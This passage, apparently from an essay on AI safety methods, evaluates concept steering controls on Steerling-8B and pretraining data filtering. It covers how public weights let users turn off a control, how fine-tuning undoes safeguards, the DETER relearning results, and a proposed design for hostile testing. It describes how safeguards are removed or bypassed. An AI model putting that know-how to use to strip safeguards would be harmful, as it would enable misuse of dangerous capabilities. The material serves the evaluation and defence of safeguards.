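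Part of the remedy is conditional steering, which switches a control on only if the prompt's hidden state resembles those the control is meant for. This usually reduced the unwanted changes but didn't eliminate them. For bias, the test prompts were so similar to ordinary ones that the control came on too often. In Llama 3.1 8B, conditional steering against one kind of hallucination still made the model more biased, worse at moral questions and more likely to answer harmful requests.

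None of these three studies tested Steerling-8B, whose controls may behave differently. But their results are a good reason to repeat every safety test after switching on any control, even one meant to correct a harmless fault. For example, the bank that suppressed "sports betting" in its budgeting assistant tested gambling advice and other budgeting questions, but not whether the assistant still refused to help with fraud.

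### Public weights

Steerling-8B's weights are public, and a concept control doesn't change them. Someone who downloads the model and wants harmful answers can leave the control off, which takes no skill and brings the attack success rate back to 80%. Guide Labs could build a suppression into the released file, but anyone with the file could remove it. The sixth premise is therefore false for deliberate misuse of public models. Concept controls can still help with accidental faults in such models, because a company that runs its own copy has good reason to leave a helpful control on.

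Suppressing a model's knowledge changes only how the model uses it, and the knowledge stays in the weights. If training had removed the knowledge, someone with the weights would have to teach it to the model again, with about as much effort as the first time.

Fine-tuning has one clear advantage here, because anyone who copies the weights also copies its effects. But it also often suppresses knowledge instead of removing it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) report in *Deep Ignorance* that further fine-tuning could consistently undo existing safeguards of this kind within a few hundred steps. In their own tests, even fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopaedia text quickly disabled a leading safeguard, so a company could remove it by accident while adapting the model to its own documents.

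O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch after filtering out text about biology that might help someone make a weapon. The stricter version of the filter removed all documents flagged by a list of keywords, which made up 8% to 9% of the total. In the other version, a small classifier checked the flagged documents and cleared some of them. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training, and the models did no worse on unrelated subjects. They resisted up to 10,000 steps of hostile fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as the best safeguards added after training.

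However, the filtered models could still answer well about facts they had never learned when the prompt contained a document with the relevant information. Adding a safeguard after training helped prevent this, but no combination of defences worked when the researchers both fine-tuned the models and supplied documents.

Filtering whole documents can also remove a lot of useful text, because unwanted tokens often appear in otherwise harmless documents (*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, 2026). The same paper says most leading laboratories already use some basic data filtering.

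The newest work trains against the unwanted knowledge during the main training run. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. It filtered out medical documents, then followed every 50 ordinary training steps with one that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed text. It measured resistance to relearning by how many tokens of medical papers the model had to be fine-tuned on before it predicted such papers as well as a model trained on unfiltered data.

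| Method | Smallest model (113 million parameters) | Largest model (1 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 0.13 million tokens | 0.10 million tokens |
| Filtering documents, then unlearning after training | 0.17 million | 0.15 million |
| Filtering single tokens | 0.16 million | 0.23 million |
| Filtering documents and training against some of the removed text | 0.39 million | 2.09 million |

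For the largest model, the new method multiplied the effort by about 20, with almost no loss on general text and some extra loss on biology. Unlearning after training added much less effort. But at roughly 100,000 tokens per book, the new method raises the effort from one book to about 21, which wouldn't stop a determined person. Its advantage grew with model size, but these models are too small to show whether that would continue.

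Filtering looks far weaker in this table than in *Deep Ignorance*, probably because the tests differ. The table measures how well a model predicts medical papers, which can improve just by picking up their style, while *Deep Ignorance* used questions about facts. In both, interventions before or during the main training run were harder to undo than later ones.

Neither approach would help much when a company discovers a fault in an existing model, because the company would have to train a new one from scratch. Both are also better suited to removing knowledge than to changing behavior. A developer can find and remove documents about dangerous viruses, but there is no similar set of documents whose removal would stop a model from flattering people, and GPT-4o's sycophancy came mainly from reward signals.

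### What a fair hostile test would include

Guide Labs could test the sixth premise for a hosted model by keeping the control and its strength constant and giving access to outside testers who know how the control works, since hostile users may well find this out, particularly if the maker has published it. The testers would need a stated limit on time and attempts. The company should report how many requests got a harmful answer within one, ten and a hundred tries, along with the worst category of request.

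The testers should attack an uncontrolled copy of the model, a fine-tuned copy and a copy with a carefully written system prompt, using the same resources for each. The uncontrolled copy shows whether an attack confuses the model so badly that its answers are useless even without the control, as may have happened with Ding and colleagues' encoded questions. The testers should also give each copy harmless requests on neighbouring subjects and run the usual tests of bias, sycophancy and refusal. If the company plans to use input filters or account limits, the testers should attack the control alone as well as the whole system, because the filters or limits could block attacks that the control would miss.

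If a model's weights are public, testers should start with the concept control switched off and be free to fine-tune the model. They should measure how much text and computing they need to restore the unwanted ability, which is roughly what Glarou and Jaggi measured. A concept control would score zero, because switching it off restores the ability without any fine-tuning.
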